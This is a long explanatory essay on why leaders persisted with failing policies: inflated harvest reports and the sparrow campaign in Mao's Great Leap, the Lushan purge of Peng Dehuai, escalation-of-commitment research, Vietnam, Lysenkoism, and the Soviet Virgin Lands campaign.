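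### Why Mao did not discount enough

China's leaders knew that the reports were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao an estimate of the year's harvest that explicitly allowed for local exaggeration. He put it at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. According to a later recalculation, the real figure was 200 million. Like Prendergast's minister, Tan had discounted the reports he received, but even his guaranteed minimum was almost twice the recalculated figure.

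Fan and colleagues attribute Beijing's belief to wishful thinking. Mao wanted the Leap to succeed, and he believed that some rivalry over records was good for morale. That is plausible, but even a less hopeful leader would have struggled to judge the harvest, because the exaggeration varied so much between provinces. Together, the provinces claimed roughly two and a quarter times what they had grown. If Beijing had known this and divided every report by 2.25, it would have credited Shandong with 22 million tons instead of the actual 12 million, and Jilin with 2.7 million instead of 5.3 million. The national total would have been right, but the state would still have taken far too much grain from Shandong.

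The old habit of under-reporting harvests may also have misled the leaders, because they had learned to expect figures that were too low. Grain deliveries should have exposed the false reports, but they could seem to confirm them. An official who had claimed a record harvest had to hand over grain to match, and he could find it by leaving the villagers less to eat, so full trains still arrived in the cities.

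A dictator's subjects have more to hide than a firm's employees. In what the economist Ronald Wintrobe named the "dictator's dilemma", repression frightens people into hiding their discontent, which makes the ruler less secure because he no longer knows who is against him. Wintrobe (2001) holds that every dictator is necessarily uncertain how much support he has, and that repression alone is therefore not enough for him. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, examine the argument with a formal model. They find the dilemma where a regime is so repressive that the opposition can't judge the dictator's popularity either. He must then decide whether to mobilise his security forces without knowing whether there is a threat.

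The economist Timur Kuran calls what the subjects do "preference falsification", which means misstating in public what one wants in private, under pressure from others. It tends to spread, because each person who joins in makes the apparent consensus more convincing to the next.

Both ideas concern opinions, while a harvest can be weighed. But in 1958 reporting a harvest also meant expressing an opinion. Mao had condemned caution about growth as "rightist conservatism", so an official's superiors would treat his harvest figure as a sign of his loyalty, and an ordinary figure as an admission that he doubted the Leap, whatever he had meant by it. By late 1960 Mao seems to have suspected that his colleagues were misleading him too. He asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

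## What did killing the sparrows do to the harvest?

While local officials claimed record harvests, one of Mao's campaigns was probably making the real ones smaller. In 1955, as the party drafted a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers complained that sparrows were eating their grain. Mao put the birds on a list of "four pests" for the whole country to eliminate, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. Few people objected to killing the other three, which spread disease. Sparrows were accused of eating around 1.8 kilograms of grain each per year (Salvador, 2023).

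Large-scale killing began in the spring of 1958. Local leaders set up "sparrow suppression headquarters" and sent out schoolchildren, state employees and volunteers to pull down nests, break eggs and shoot birds with slingshots. Crowds banged pots and gongs wherever sparrows tried to land, to keep them flying until they dropped from exhaustion. Grimm (1979), in *Ornithology in the People's Republic of China (PRC)*, retells the writer Han Suyin's account of a three-day campaign in Beijing that killed 800,000 birds. When the Polish embassy refused to let the hunters in, people drummed outside for two days, and the staff had to clear away the dead sparrows with shovels.

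The usual estimate is that the campaign killed about two billion birds nationwide in two years. The Wikipedia article *Eliminate Sparrows campaign* attributes 2.11 billion to the office of the national health campaign, but also gives an incomplete count of just over 200 million for 1958. According to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), researchers are sceptical of the larger figure because local officials had political reasons to report more dead birds. Even so, sparrows became nearly extinct in most of China.

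If each sparrow ate 1.8 kilograms of grain a year, as charged, two billion sparrows ate about 3.6 million tons. That is less than 2 per cent of the 1958 harvest and roughly the most the campaign could have saved.

### Why the damage comes late

Frank, Wang and colleagues explain in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025) that sparrows live mostly on grain and other crops in winter. In spring and summer they also catch insects, including crop pests such as locusts, rice borers and planthoppers. Insects can make up 70 to 80 per cent of the diet of fledglings.

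Ecologists often describe a predator and its prey with the two Lotka–Volterra equations. Here x is the number of pests and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = rx − αxy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

The pests would multiply at the rate r if nothing ate them. The parameter α sets how many pests each predator catches, β sets how many new predators those meals support, and D is the rate at which predators die. The number of pests holds steady when predators eat them as fast as they breed, which happens when the number of predators, y, equals r/α.

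Suppose the pests would double every month if nothing ate them, and a village permanently cuts the number of predators by a fifth. The remaining predators eat only four-fifths of the new pests, so the pest population grows at a fifth of the rate it would without predators and doubles in five months. If the village kills all the predators, there are 64 times as many pests after six months, unless they run out of food first.

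Killing the sparrows increases the number of pests only after the surviving insects have bred, so the crop losses come later. In this model, the pests keep increasing until the predators return to their old number.

Frank and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times with different settings, each time removing between 1 and 20 per cent of all the predators that eat crop pests, of which sparrows were only some. Crop damage rose by up to 40 per cent. They call the exercise illustrative because nobody has measured the model's settings for China around 1960. It shows that a noticeable loss was possible even if most other predators survived, but the range is too wide to show how large the loss was. An ecologist in 1957 could have predicted that killing sparrows would increase crop damage, but could hardly have predicted by how much.

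### Comparing counties

The harvest loss is difficult to measure because nobody had counted the sparrows before the campaign. The kill figures are unreliable, and provinces that hunted sparrows eagerly may have pursued other destructive policies just as eagerly. Frank and colleagues therefore estimated where sparrows would naturally have lived. They used modern sightings by amateur birdwatchers to work out which climates, soils and elevations the birds favour, then scored each county on how well it suited them.

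They then compared harvests before and after 1958 in counties more and less suitable for sparrows. The harvest figures come from the gazetteers of 610 rural counties. Committees compiled these local histories mostly in the 1990s, when officials no longer had a reason to inflate the figures.

Compared with 1954–57, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost a further 5.3 per cent of its rice and 8.7 per cent of its wheat in 1958–61. Nationally, the estimated loss for 1959–61 is 27 million tons, or about 9 million tons a year, which is two and a half times what the birds supposedly ate. This loss accounts for 19.6 per cent of the total fall in crop output, though the share ranges from about 13 to 26 per cent under other assumptions.

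The counties that suited sparrows best also had to give up a larger share of what they grew. The next table compares counties that scored above the median for sparrow suitability with the other counties. Each figure shows the change in the gap between the two groups relative to 1957. The average county in the sample grew about 60,000 tons of rice and 13,000 tons of wheat a year.

| Year | Rice (thousand tons per county) | Wheat (thousand tons per county) | Share of harvest procured (percentage points) | Deaths per 1,000 people |
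|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | −13.8 | +0.6 | +1 | +0.9 |
| 1958 | −10.7 | +0.6 | +1 | +2.4 |
| 1959 | −14.7 | −1.0 | +3* | +8.0* |
| 1960 | −14.8* | −0.8 | +1 | +13.1* |
| 1961 | −20.6 | −2.6* | −4* | −0.6 |
| 1962 | −23.2 | −1.4 | −1 | −0.8 |

*Statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

The state took an extra 3 percentage points of the harvest from these counties in 1959, and deaths there rose most in 1960, which fits this sequence. Rigid procurement can explain why the state didn't take less from these counties, but not why it took more. Frank and colleagues suggest that Beijing raised its demands because it expected fields without sparrows to yield more. Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier who had guaranteed Mao 375 million tons of grain, claimed in 1960 that yields were growing steadily and that the campaign had greatly reduced the damage from sparrows. His claim is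 only indirect evidence of how officials set the quotas.

The rice column is less convincing, because the gap was nearly as large in 1956, before the mass killing began, as in 1959. A few extreme values seem to explain much of this. When the researchers trimmed the top and bottom 1 per cent, the gap was about 4,000 tons in 1956, 8,000 in 1959 and 11,000 in 1960. So a real decline probably remains, but the estimates for single years are uncertain.

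### What else could produce the pattern

The comparison relies on the assumption that harvests in the two groups of counties would have continued to rise and fall together without the campaign. The suitability score depends on climate, so a drought in the climates sparrows favour could be mistaken for the effect of killing them. Frank and colleagues allowed for each year's weather, and the rice estimates barely changed. They also allowed for how well each county suited each crop.

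Political zeal is harder to rule out. Provinces that reported killing more sparrows per square kilometre did not stand out for steel production or for purges of supposed rightists. They did have more people eating in communal kitchens, although three unusual provinces account for most of that link. Shaoda Wang, a co-author, told VoxDev that he saw no obvious reason why a county's suitability for sparrows should correlate with its officials' incentives. This is a fair point and the main advantage of using the suitability score instead of the kill counts.

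The score could also be based on the wrong species. Frank and colleagues name the house sparrow as the dominant species, but Grimm says the official target was the Eurasian tree sparrow. The two are close relatives, but if they favour different places, the comparison puts some counties in the wrong group. Random errors of this kind would usually make the measured effect too small.

Nobody kept systematic records of the insects, so the study's evidence that they multiplied after the sparrows were killed is indirect. It comes from sweet potatoes, which grow underground, where locusts do less harm. Sweet potato output rose in the counties that suited sparrows, while grain output fell. But after 1960 the government let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves, exempt from state procurement, and the hungriest counties had the most reason to plant them whether or not they had locusts.

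Estimating a national total from the differences between counties also requires assuming that counties with a score of zero lost nothing. Locusts can fly between counties, so those counties may have had losses too, which would make the true total larger. The study is also still a working paper, and VoxDev listed it as an unpublished manuscript in May 2026.

### Did the sparrows cause the famine?

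Frank and colleagues attribute 1.95 million deaths to the sparrow campaign, or 6.5 per cent of the famine's total. That figure is near the top of their range, which runs from 1.8 per cent (about 550,000 deaths) to 6.7 per cent. These estimates do not support the popular story, repeated in *Mao's War Against the Sparrows That Brought China to Its Knees* (Sanchez, 2026), that the attack on sparrows unleashed the famine.

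Killing the sparrows did its damage by shrinking the harvest. Frank and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that the smaller harvest would have caused all these deaths without the procurement rules.

Kasahara and Li's estimates allow a rough check on the 6.5 per cent figure. In their model, a harvest as large as that of 1957 would have reduced excess deaths in 1960 by 45 per cent. If the sparrow campaign caused a fifth of the shortfall, avoiding that part might have reduced those deaths by about 9 per cent. The two figures are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both studies use the same county death records.

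### The warnings and the reversal

Biologists objected publicly in the autumn of 1956, more than a year before the mass killing. The best known, Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Zhu added that cities in the United States and Australia had brought in sparrows to control insects, and he asked for more research before any decision. The Prussian precedent was relevant to China because sparrows there ate insects too.

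In January 1957 Zhou Jianren, the vice-minister of education, replied in the *Beijing Daily* that sparrows were undoubtedly pests. He dismissed the idea of a balance in nature as a leftover from the old society, and said it made people afraid to transform the natural world. A trial in a few counties would have tested the two views, but the government went straight to a national campaign.

By the spring of 1959 insects had stripped the leaves from street trees in many cities. But in July Mao told party leaders that sparrows still had to be eliminated. On 27 November Zhang Jingfu, the party secretary of the Academy, sent him a report on the harm and good that sparrows do, with data on their diet and findings from foreign research. Two days later Mao ordered officials to circulate it. The Academy held two meetings and set up a research group on 4 March 1960. On 18 March, before the group could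 have learned much, Mao told the country to stop killing sparrows and to kill bedbugs instead.

So this correction took less than four months from the Academy's report, although it came more than three years after the first objections. Beijing did not ease its grain demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Why Mao gave way sooner on sparrows is partly guesswork, but several differences probably helped:

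- Replacing one pest on the list with another let the campaign continue, so nobody had to admit that the Great Leap had failed.
- Anyone in a city could see the bare trees, whereas news of a failed harvest had to pass through officials who feared for their jobs.
- The scientists had no harvest targets to meet, and a senior party official put their case to Mao in a report that weighed both sides.
- Stopping cost the government almost nothing, because most of the sparrows were already dead. Lower procurement would have meant less grain for the cities and for export.

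Withdrawing the order did not bring back the birds, and harvests in the counties best suited to sparrows did not recover until around 1964 or 1965. According to many accounts, China also imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Frank and colleagues repeat this but could not find formal confirmation of the purchase. Even if it happened, it would have replaced only one of every 8,000 birds the campaign reportedly killed.

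During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, Red Guards targeted scientists who had been right about the sparrows. They accused Zhu Xi, who had died in 1962, of having opposed Mao, and dug up his bones. They also persecuted the ornithologist Tso-hsin Cheng for expressing reservations about exterminating sparrows, although he had written pamphlets on how to kill them.

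## Why did Mao press on after the warnings?

In late autumn 1958, while officials were still claiming record harvests, Mao condemned much of their treatment of the peasants. According to *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006), he objected to exhausting labour without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He also recognised that campaigns against "rightists" were a major cause, because the pressure had led officials to pursue production at the expense of people's livelihood. He demanded that officials deal with these abuses, but would not accept that only abandoning the Leap could end them.

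A partial retreat followed. In March and April 1959 commune officials had to return property they had taken from the villages, and by the summer about half of the communal canteens had closed. In July the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province, and most wanted the retreat to go further. Time's *No Dissent*, a first-hand account, describes an upbeat mood at the start and an expectation that the Central Committee would soften the radical policies.

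### The Lushan conference

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and one of Mao's oldest comrades, had seen some of the damage himself. On a tour of Hunan in 1958, a disabled veteran slipped him a note. The veteran wrote that grain lay scattered because the young and strong had gone to the steel mills, and he begged Peng to speak up for the people. On 14 July 1959 Peng wrote Mao a private letter. He praised the Leap's achievements, then complained of exaggerated reports, waste in steelmaking and "petit-bourgeois fanaticism". Mao circulated Peng's letter (1959) among the other leaders.

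Mao answered his critics on 23 July in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959). He admitted that officials had robbed the peasants, but said the party had stopped this within about a month. He called the shortages of vegetables, soap and hair-grips temporary. He said his critics were not rightists, but were only "thirty kilometres away" from the rightists.

The speech was fairly moderate on policy. Mao said he would be content if a third of the country's canteens survived, and called himself a "middle-of-the-roader" on how many to close. He was much less moderate about loyalty. He said that if the government did so badly that it deserved to fall, he would lead the peasants to overthrow it, and that if the army would not follow him, he would find another one.

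By the time the meetings ended on 16 August, the leadership had condemned Peng and his allies as an anti-party clique. Peng lost his post and wrote a letter of recantation (1959) in which he thanked Mao for his patience and blamed his own bourgeois outlook. According to a London Review of Books review of the journalist Yang Jisheng's book *Tombstone*, Liu Shaoqi, Zhou Enlai and several other leaders had shared Peng's misgivings, but all of them sided with Mao once he had declared Peng a traitor. The purge of people who still dissented reached down to the villages.

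The same review reports that when the food minister promised an excellent harvest, Mao pushed to procure 55 million tons of grain as a first step and suggested telling the peasants to eat "chaff and herbs for half the year". He thought that things would turn around after one to three years of hardship. The state went on to collect 64 million tons in 1959. False harvest figures can explain why Mao thought China had plenty of grain, but not why he suggested that peasants live on chaff, since he must have known this meant they would be short of food.

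Into the spring of 1960, Mao promoted both the new campaign against rightists and the policies he had condemned in 1958. He then expressed concern about abnormal deaths again, but did not apply enough pressure to stop them. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have known what harm reviving the Leap would do, and that he wilfully ignored the lessons of its first phase to pursue extreme ideological and developmental goals.

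Mao should have known that the worst abuses were not over, but judging by his speech, he may have believed that the spring's corrections had ended them. But that would not explain why he started another campaign against rightists less than a year after identifying such campaigns as a cause of the abuses.

### When is persistence a mistake?

One possible explanation is what psychologists call escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course because one has already chosen it or invested in it. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, explains how a cycle can form. Someone who has suffered a setback can often recover the loss by committing more, but if that fails, there is a larger loss to recover.

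The word "because" matters in this definition, since people also persist with failing projects for good reasons. Suppose a county has spent 80 million yuan on a dam and needs another 30 million to finish it. If the finished dam will be worth 50 million, the county should finish it, because it gains 20 million from this point on. The county will lose 60 million on the whole project, but it would lose 80 million if it stopped now.

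Then engineers discover that silt will soon fill the reservoir, so the finished dam will be worth only 20 million. Finishing it would now lose another 10 million, so the county should stop. The 80 million is gone whatever the county does and should not affect either decision. A county secretary who completes the silted dam to avoid "wasting" the 80 million is escalating. One way to detect escalation is to ask whether a new secretary who had no part in starting the dam would finish it.

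The old secretary might also have a selfish reason to continue. If his superiors would dismiss him for abandoning the dam, and he values his post more than 10 million yuan of the county's money, then finishing it is rational for him but bad for the county. This would be an objective failure rather than the commitment failure of escalation, but an observer who sees only the construction work cannot distinguish the two.

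### What the experiments found

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into their own failures. He had 240 business students play the part of an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for development. The others read that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided a further $20 million between the two.

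Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen that choice fail gave the division about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Since the business prospects were the same whoever had made the first choice, Staw concluded that the students in the first group were trying to justify their earlier decision.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated the scenario into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. However, the researchers did not ask those who made the first choice to justify it briefly, as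 Staw had. If escalation comes from a need to defend oneself, that step may have strengthened the effect in Staw's study.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists this attempt as failed and one from 2022 as mixed. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Białek and colleagues also mention a study in which German participants escalated their commitment and Chinese participants did not.

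*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis of what drives escalation. Averaging them reduces random error, but it does not remove the bias that arises if journals prefer positive results, so the failed replications still count against the effect.

The evidence is better for the broader sunk-cost effect, in which past investment of any kind influences a decision. A meta-analysis of 98 measurements found clear evidence of the effect, although its size depended on the type of decision. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for a better one. About 23 per cent kept the worse lottery. People's general tendency to overvalue things they own explained only about a third of this effect.

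These findings make it plausible that a ruler would escalate, but they are weak evidence that Mao did. The average behavior of students in a single session cannot show why one man acted as he did over eighteen months. Mao also had much more to lose than the students, including his reputation and possibly his position, so the experiments might well understate the pressure on him.

The timing also fits Staw's result poorly. In the experiment, bad results alone made people invest more, but Mao eased off when he received bad news in the autumn of 1958. He pressed on after a colleague had criticised him. He also called off the killing of sparrows within four months of the Academy's report, the same winter he was reviving the rest of the Leap.

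Research on banks offers a closer comparison, because it concerns real decisions inside an organisation. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, found that loan officers escalated their commitment less when the bank monitored them more closely or gave the decision to someone else. But some officers resisted marking a borrower as riskier when doing so would have triggered the bank's intervention, and escalated their commitment to these borrowers. Chinese county officials had a similar reason to hide a famine. Nobody could have taken the decision about the Leap away from Mao.

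### How bad news can support a policy

Escalation, as Staw tested it, requires a decision-maker who can see that his choice has gone badly. Mao may have avoided that conclusion through ideological self-justification, which means blaming every failure on something other than the policy. He could say that enemies had sabotaged it, peasants had hidden the grain, or officials had lacked the will to carry it out.

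The belief in hidden grain shows how this can happen without any mistake in reasoning. Suppose a county secretary is 80 per cent sure that his villages had a good harvest, and then their deliveries come in low. A bad harvest would certainly cause low deliveries. If he thinks villages with a good harvest would hide enough grain to make deliveries this low only one time in ten, he should now be about 29 per cent sure that the harvest was good (0.08 ÷ 0.28). If he thinks they would do so nine times in ten, he can still be 78 per cent sure (0.72 ÷ 0.92).

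The second secretary will search the houses and probably find some grain, because hungry families hide what little they have. Each discovery will seem to confirm his theory. He would need evidence that hoarding could not explain, such as a count of the dead, to change his mind. In 1959 an official who sent him such a count risked being called a rightist.

At Lushan, Mao mostly blamed weak will. He told the leaders that most comrades needed to strengthen their backbones, and that people who wavered in a crisis lacked resolution. He cited Zhou Enlai, who had publicly confessed to excessive caution the year before, as a man who had once wavered but now stood firm. In a text of 2 August 1959 in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao told a critic that the critic's old illness had returned, and compared it to malaria.

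In another speech in the *Selected Works*, Mao complained that his critics had sat through one conference after another without objecting and then seized on shortages of pork, soap and even umbrellas. He took their earlier silence as a sign of bad faith, but the way Zhou was treated in 1958 is enough to explain it.

If the problem is weak will, the remedy is more pressure, but pressure had already led officials to overwork the peasants and falsify harvest figures. Experiments suggest that self-justification can affect how people judge evidence as well as what they say in public. In one set of experiments, participants responsible for a failing course of action evaluated information in a way that favoured investing more in it.

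Mao also argued against publishing bad news at all. He said at Lushan that China had about 700,000 production brigades, and that if each made one error and the newspapers printed them all, the state would collapse. He admitted that he was exaggerating. But the argument fails even if errors were that common, because news that the same thing had gone wrong in thousands of brigades would have been a reason to change the policy.

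### Did he press on to keep power?

In a rival account, Mao acted rationally to protect his position. A CIA study of Chinese leadership struggles describes Lushan as the first open attack on his personal leadership and programmes since 1935. Peng's letter was private and respectful, but he was the minister in charge of the army, and Mao's remark about finding another army suggests that he had this in mind. According to the London Review of Books, Mao repeatedly urged officials to speak honestly and praised them when they occasionally did, so long as his own leadership was not at stake.

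Persistence can also win trust. In one experiment, observers entrusted 29 per cent more money to people who had stuck with a failing course. If Mao's followers judged him similarly, admitting that the Leap had failed might have lost him support he needed.

The two accounts predict different behavior from Mao after he defeated Peng. He had retreated in the spring of 1959 without losing office. A ruler who cared only about his position could have resumed that retreat after August, when Peng was disgraced and nobody was left to claim credit for it. Instead, Mao pushed the radical policies for at least another six months, which counts against the simplest version of the power account.

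Its defenders can reply that a retreat in the autumn would have proved Peng right, or that Mao still felt threatened. Scholars disagree about how secure he was. In *Between Two Plenums*, Joffe (1975) argues that other leaders challenged Mao's personal power at the major party meetings after Lushan. The political scientist Frederick Teiwes holds that Mao remained dominant until the Cultural Revolution, and that policy changed when Mao changed his mind. If Teiwes is right, Mao seems to have had little to fear in early 1960.

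Private records could settle more than speeches can. If Mao had told a confidant that the Leap had failed while he was defending it in public, that would strongly support the power account. His remark about chaff and herbs points the other way. It reads like a plan by someone who expected the policy to succeed after a few hard years, although it also shows how much hardship he was willing to impose on other people in the meantime. (Whether he accepted their deaths as well is a separate question.)

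The most plausible explanation combines the two. In his speech of 23 July, Mao was moderate about canteens but fierce about loyalty, which suggests he attacked Peng mainly to protect his authority. His belief in the Leap and his unwillingness to admit that Peng had been right about it better explain why he kept going through the winter.

### Vietnam

Leaders who face elections and a free press can also persist despite warnings. On 1 July 1965 George Ball, a senior official in the American State Department, urged President Lyndon Johnson not to commit large numbers of troops to combat in Vietnam. Ball warned that once the troops began to take heavy casualties, the United States would be unable to stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. He was describing escalation of commitment before most of it had happened. Johnson approved a large troop increase that month, and by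 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam.

Johnson's government also lost its critics. According to the London Review of Books, so many dissenting officials and officers had resigned or lost their jobs that his White House became an echo chamber for people who thought the war was going well. But Ball left office in 1966 for a career in banking, while Red Guards brutally persecuted Peng during the Cultural Revolution, which he did not survive. American critics outside the government could also keep arguing, and newspapers could print what they said.

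No one in China could have put Mao under the kind of pressure that President Johnson faced over Vietnam in early 1968. The Tet offensive, a wave of attacks on cities across South Vietnam, made official claims of progress hard to believe. On 12 March Eugene McCarthy, a senator who opposed the war, won 42 per cent of the vote in the New Hampshire Democratic primary. On 31 March Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not stand for re-election.

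Even so, the United States was slow to correct its error. The last American combat troops left Vietnam in 1973, nearly eight years after Ball's warning, whereas the Chinese government had dismantled most of the Leap within about eighteen months of Lushan. This is partly because a famine on that scale destroys the labour and grain the policy depends on, while a rich country can afford a distant war for a long time.

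Replacing the decision-maker didn't end the war quickly either. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, had not sent the troops in, so based on Staw's experiment, he should have found it easier to stop. He began to withdraw them, but about 21,000 of the 58,000 American deaths came after he took office. Like Johnson, he thought a defeat would damage the country's standing abroad.

Elections also gave Johnson a reason to escalate. Republicans had blamed President Truman for "losing" China to communism in 1949, and Johnson feared that voters would punish him for losing South Vietnam. When voters did turn against the war, they responded largely to American casualties and the draft, although most of the people killed were Vietnamese, who had no vote in American elections.

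## Why did Soviet errors in farming and water last for decades?

Three Soviet policies did their damage more slowly than the Great Leap and lasted much longer. Soviet leaders backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity for about thirty years. From 1954 they ploughed up an area of dry grassland almost the size of Sweden to grow grain, and from about 1960 they drained what was then the world's fourth-largest lake to grow cotton. People inside the system objected to all three early on.

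### Lysenko's wheat

Winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, needs a cold spell before it will flower, but a harsh winter can kill it. In the late 1920s Lysenko, who came from a Ukrainian peasant family, proposed chilling the moistened seed, a treatment botanists call vernalisation, and then sowing it in spring. Wheat grown from chilled seed ripens sooner, which can help where summers are short. But researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the method and seen no increase in yields, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019).

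Lysenko claimed that vernalisation would greatly raise yields. He also believed it changed a plant's heredity, and according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, he claimed to have turned a variety of winter wheat into spring wheat. Geneticists already knew that vernalisation does not cause inherited changes.

In November 1929 four leading plant scientists called the technique promising in an agricultural newspaper, but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it widely. In 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it at once. By 1935 it was clear that the method took far too much labour and could even do harm, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Yet farms sowed 2.1 million hectares with vernalised seed that year and 14 million in 1940, according to Huxley's *Revelations in Science*. (Huxley is a popular magazine, so these figures are only a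 rough guide.)

A fair test would have been inexpensive to run by sowing treated and untreated wheat seed side by side in many fields and checking whether the average difference in yield was larger than chance would produce. A high yield from one field of treated wheat proves very little, because ordinary Soviet wheat in the 1940s yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare, but up to 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. Lysenko rejected statistics altogether, and many of the successes he reported were imaginary.

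### How Lysenko's critics lost

Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most eminent geneticist, had collected seeds in about fifty countries because he hoped better crop varieties could end hunger. He was also the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. After the famine of 1932–33, the minister of agriculture asked him to assist Lysenko fully, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

Geneticists promised new varieties within four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. Whenever he failed, he blamed enemies and made another promise. The government dismissed Vavilov as president of the academy in 1935, and Lysenko took over the post in 1938. Between those years, the authorities shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. In 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet.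 The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940. According to The New York Review of Books, a court sentenced him to death for treason, then commuted the sentence to twenty years in a labour camp. He died of prolonged malnutrition in prison in January 1943.

Biologists resumed their objections after the war and flooded the party's Central Committee with letters. Even Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the committee's science section, criticised Lysenko's attempts to suppress other approaches. But Lysenko complained to Stalin, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, as Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology* recounts.

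Stalin had his own reasons to favour Lysenko. He believed, as Lysenko did, that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. In 1946 he had also given Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a wheat with branching heads. Lysenko promised to breed from it a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the ordinary yield, although he knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. (The Henan commune that set off the competition in false harvests in 1958 claimed the same yield.)

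From 31 July to 7 August 1948, about 700 people attended a session of the academy in Moscow. Stalin had personally reviewed Lysenko's main speech. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or asked for open discussion. In his closing remarks, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report (Lysenko, 1948, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*). Three of the eight recanted immediately, and in the end only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused to admit any "mistakes". Over the following months, the authorities dismissed or demoted several thousand people, withdrew textbooks and destroyed stocks of mutant strains geneticists used in research.

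After that, any scientist who published a trial that contradicted Lysenko would have been defying the party. His theory also began to get credit for other people's work. Pavel Lukyanenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school. If good varieties counted as evidence for Lysenko and failures as evidence of sabotage, no harvest could count against him. Mao similarly protected his belief that grain was abundant by blaming low deliveries on hoarding.

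Party ideologists planned a similar session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but according to Borinskaya and colleagues, the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. A government that suppresses its physicists will soon find that its bomb doesn't work, but it can much more easily explain away a poor harvest, which has many possible causes.

By the early 1950s Lysenko's failures were obvious enough that Stalin allowed a botanical journal to criticise him. But Stalin died in 1953, and Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields. Geneticists could not work freely until Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

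### Close planting in China

Lysenko also denied that plants of the same species compete with each other. If he had been right, a farmer could have increased the harvest by sowing more thickly.

Suppose a square metre holds 100 wheat plants and each produces 2 grams of grain, for a total of 200 grams. Without competition, 300 plants would produce 600 grams. But the plants share the same light, water and nutrients. If crowding cuts the yield to 0.6 grams per plant, the square metre produces only 180 grams, and the farmer has used three times as much seed.

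Four Moscow biologists publicly criticised Lysenko's claim in November 1947. China nevertheless followed the Soviet Union in persecuting geneticists. The Chinese government officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956, but in 1958 Mao made close planting one of eight rules for agriculture under the Great Leap. Historians commonly trace this rule to Lysenko. Studies of the causes of China's lost harvest don't estimate the effect of close planting separately, so nobody can say with confidence how much grain was lost because of it.

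### How much harm did Lysenko do?

The dates make it unlikely that Lysenko helped cause the Soviet famine of 1932–33, although popular accounts often hold him partly responsible for famines that killed millions of people. The government ordered vernalisation only in 1931, and even in 1935 the treated fields made up only about 2 per cent of the area that Soviet farms cultivated in 1940. If treatment cut the yield of those fields by a tenth, the country lost about 0.2 per cent of its crops in 1935 and 1.3 per cent in 1940.

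By 1948 Soviet farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had developed, but most of that work then stopped for more than a decade. The Soviet Union probably lost more grain, perhaps far more, from the varieties that nobody bred than from vernalisation, but any estimate would require guessing what the dismissed scientists would have achieved.

### The Virgin Lands

In February 1954 Khrushchev announced a plan to grow wheat on the dry grasslands of northern Kazakhstan and southern Siberia. His rival Georgy Malenkov, who headed the government, called it an opportunistic adventure. *Sixty years of the Virgin Lands Campaign in Russia and Kazakhstan* (Prishchepov, Petrick and colleagues, 2015) reports that Malenkov wanted to plough only 20 million hectares and spend more on fertiliser and machinery. By 1964 the campaign had covered more than 43 million hectares.

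Much of this land received less than 300 millimetres of rain a year, and frost could arrive in August. The campaign still began well. Tractors ploughed 11 million hectares in 1954, and the Soviet harvest rose by 14.7 million tonnes, even though many crops rotted because there were too few machines to gather them. Drought ruined the 1955 harvest. In 1956 the country harvested a record 125 million tonnes of grain, more than half of it from the new lands. This seemed to vindicate Khrushchev, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Virgin Lands Campaign*.

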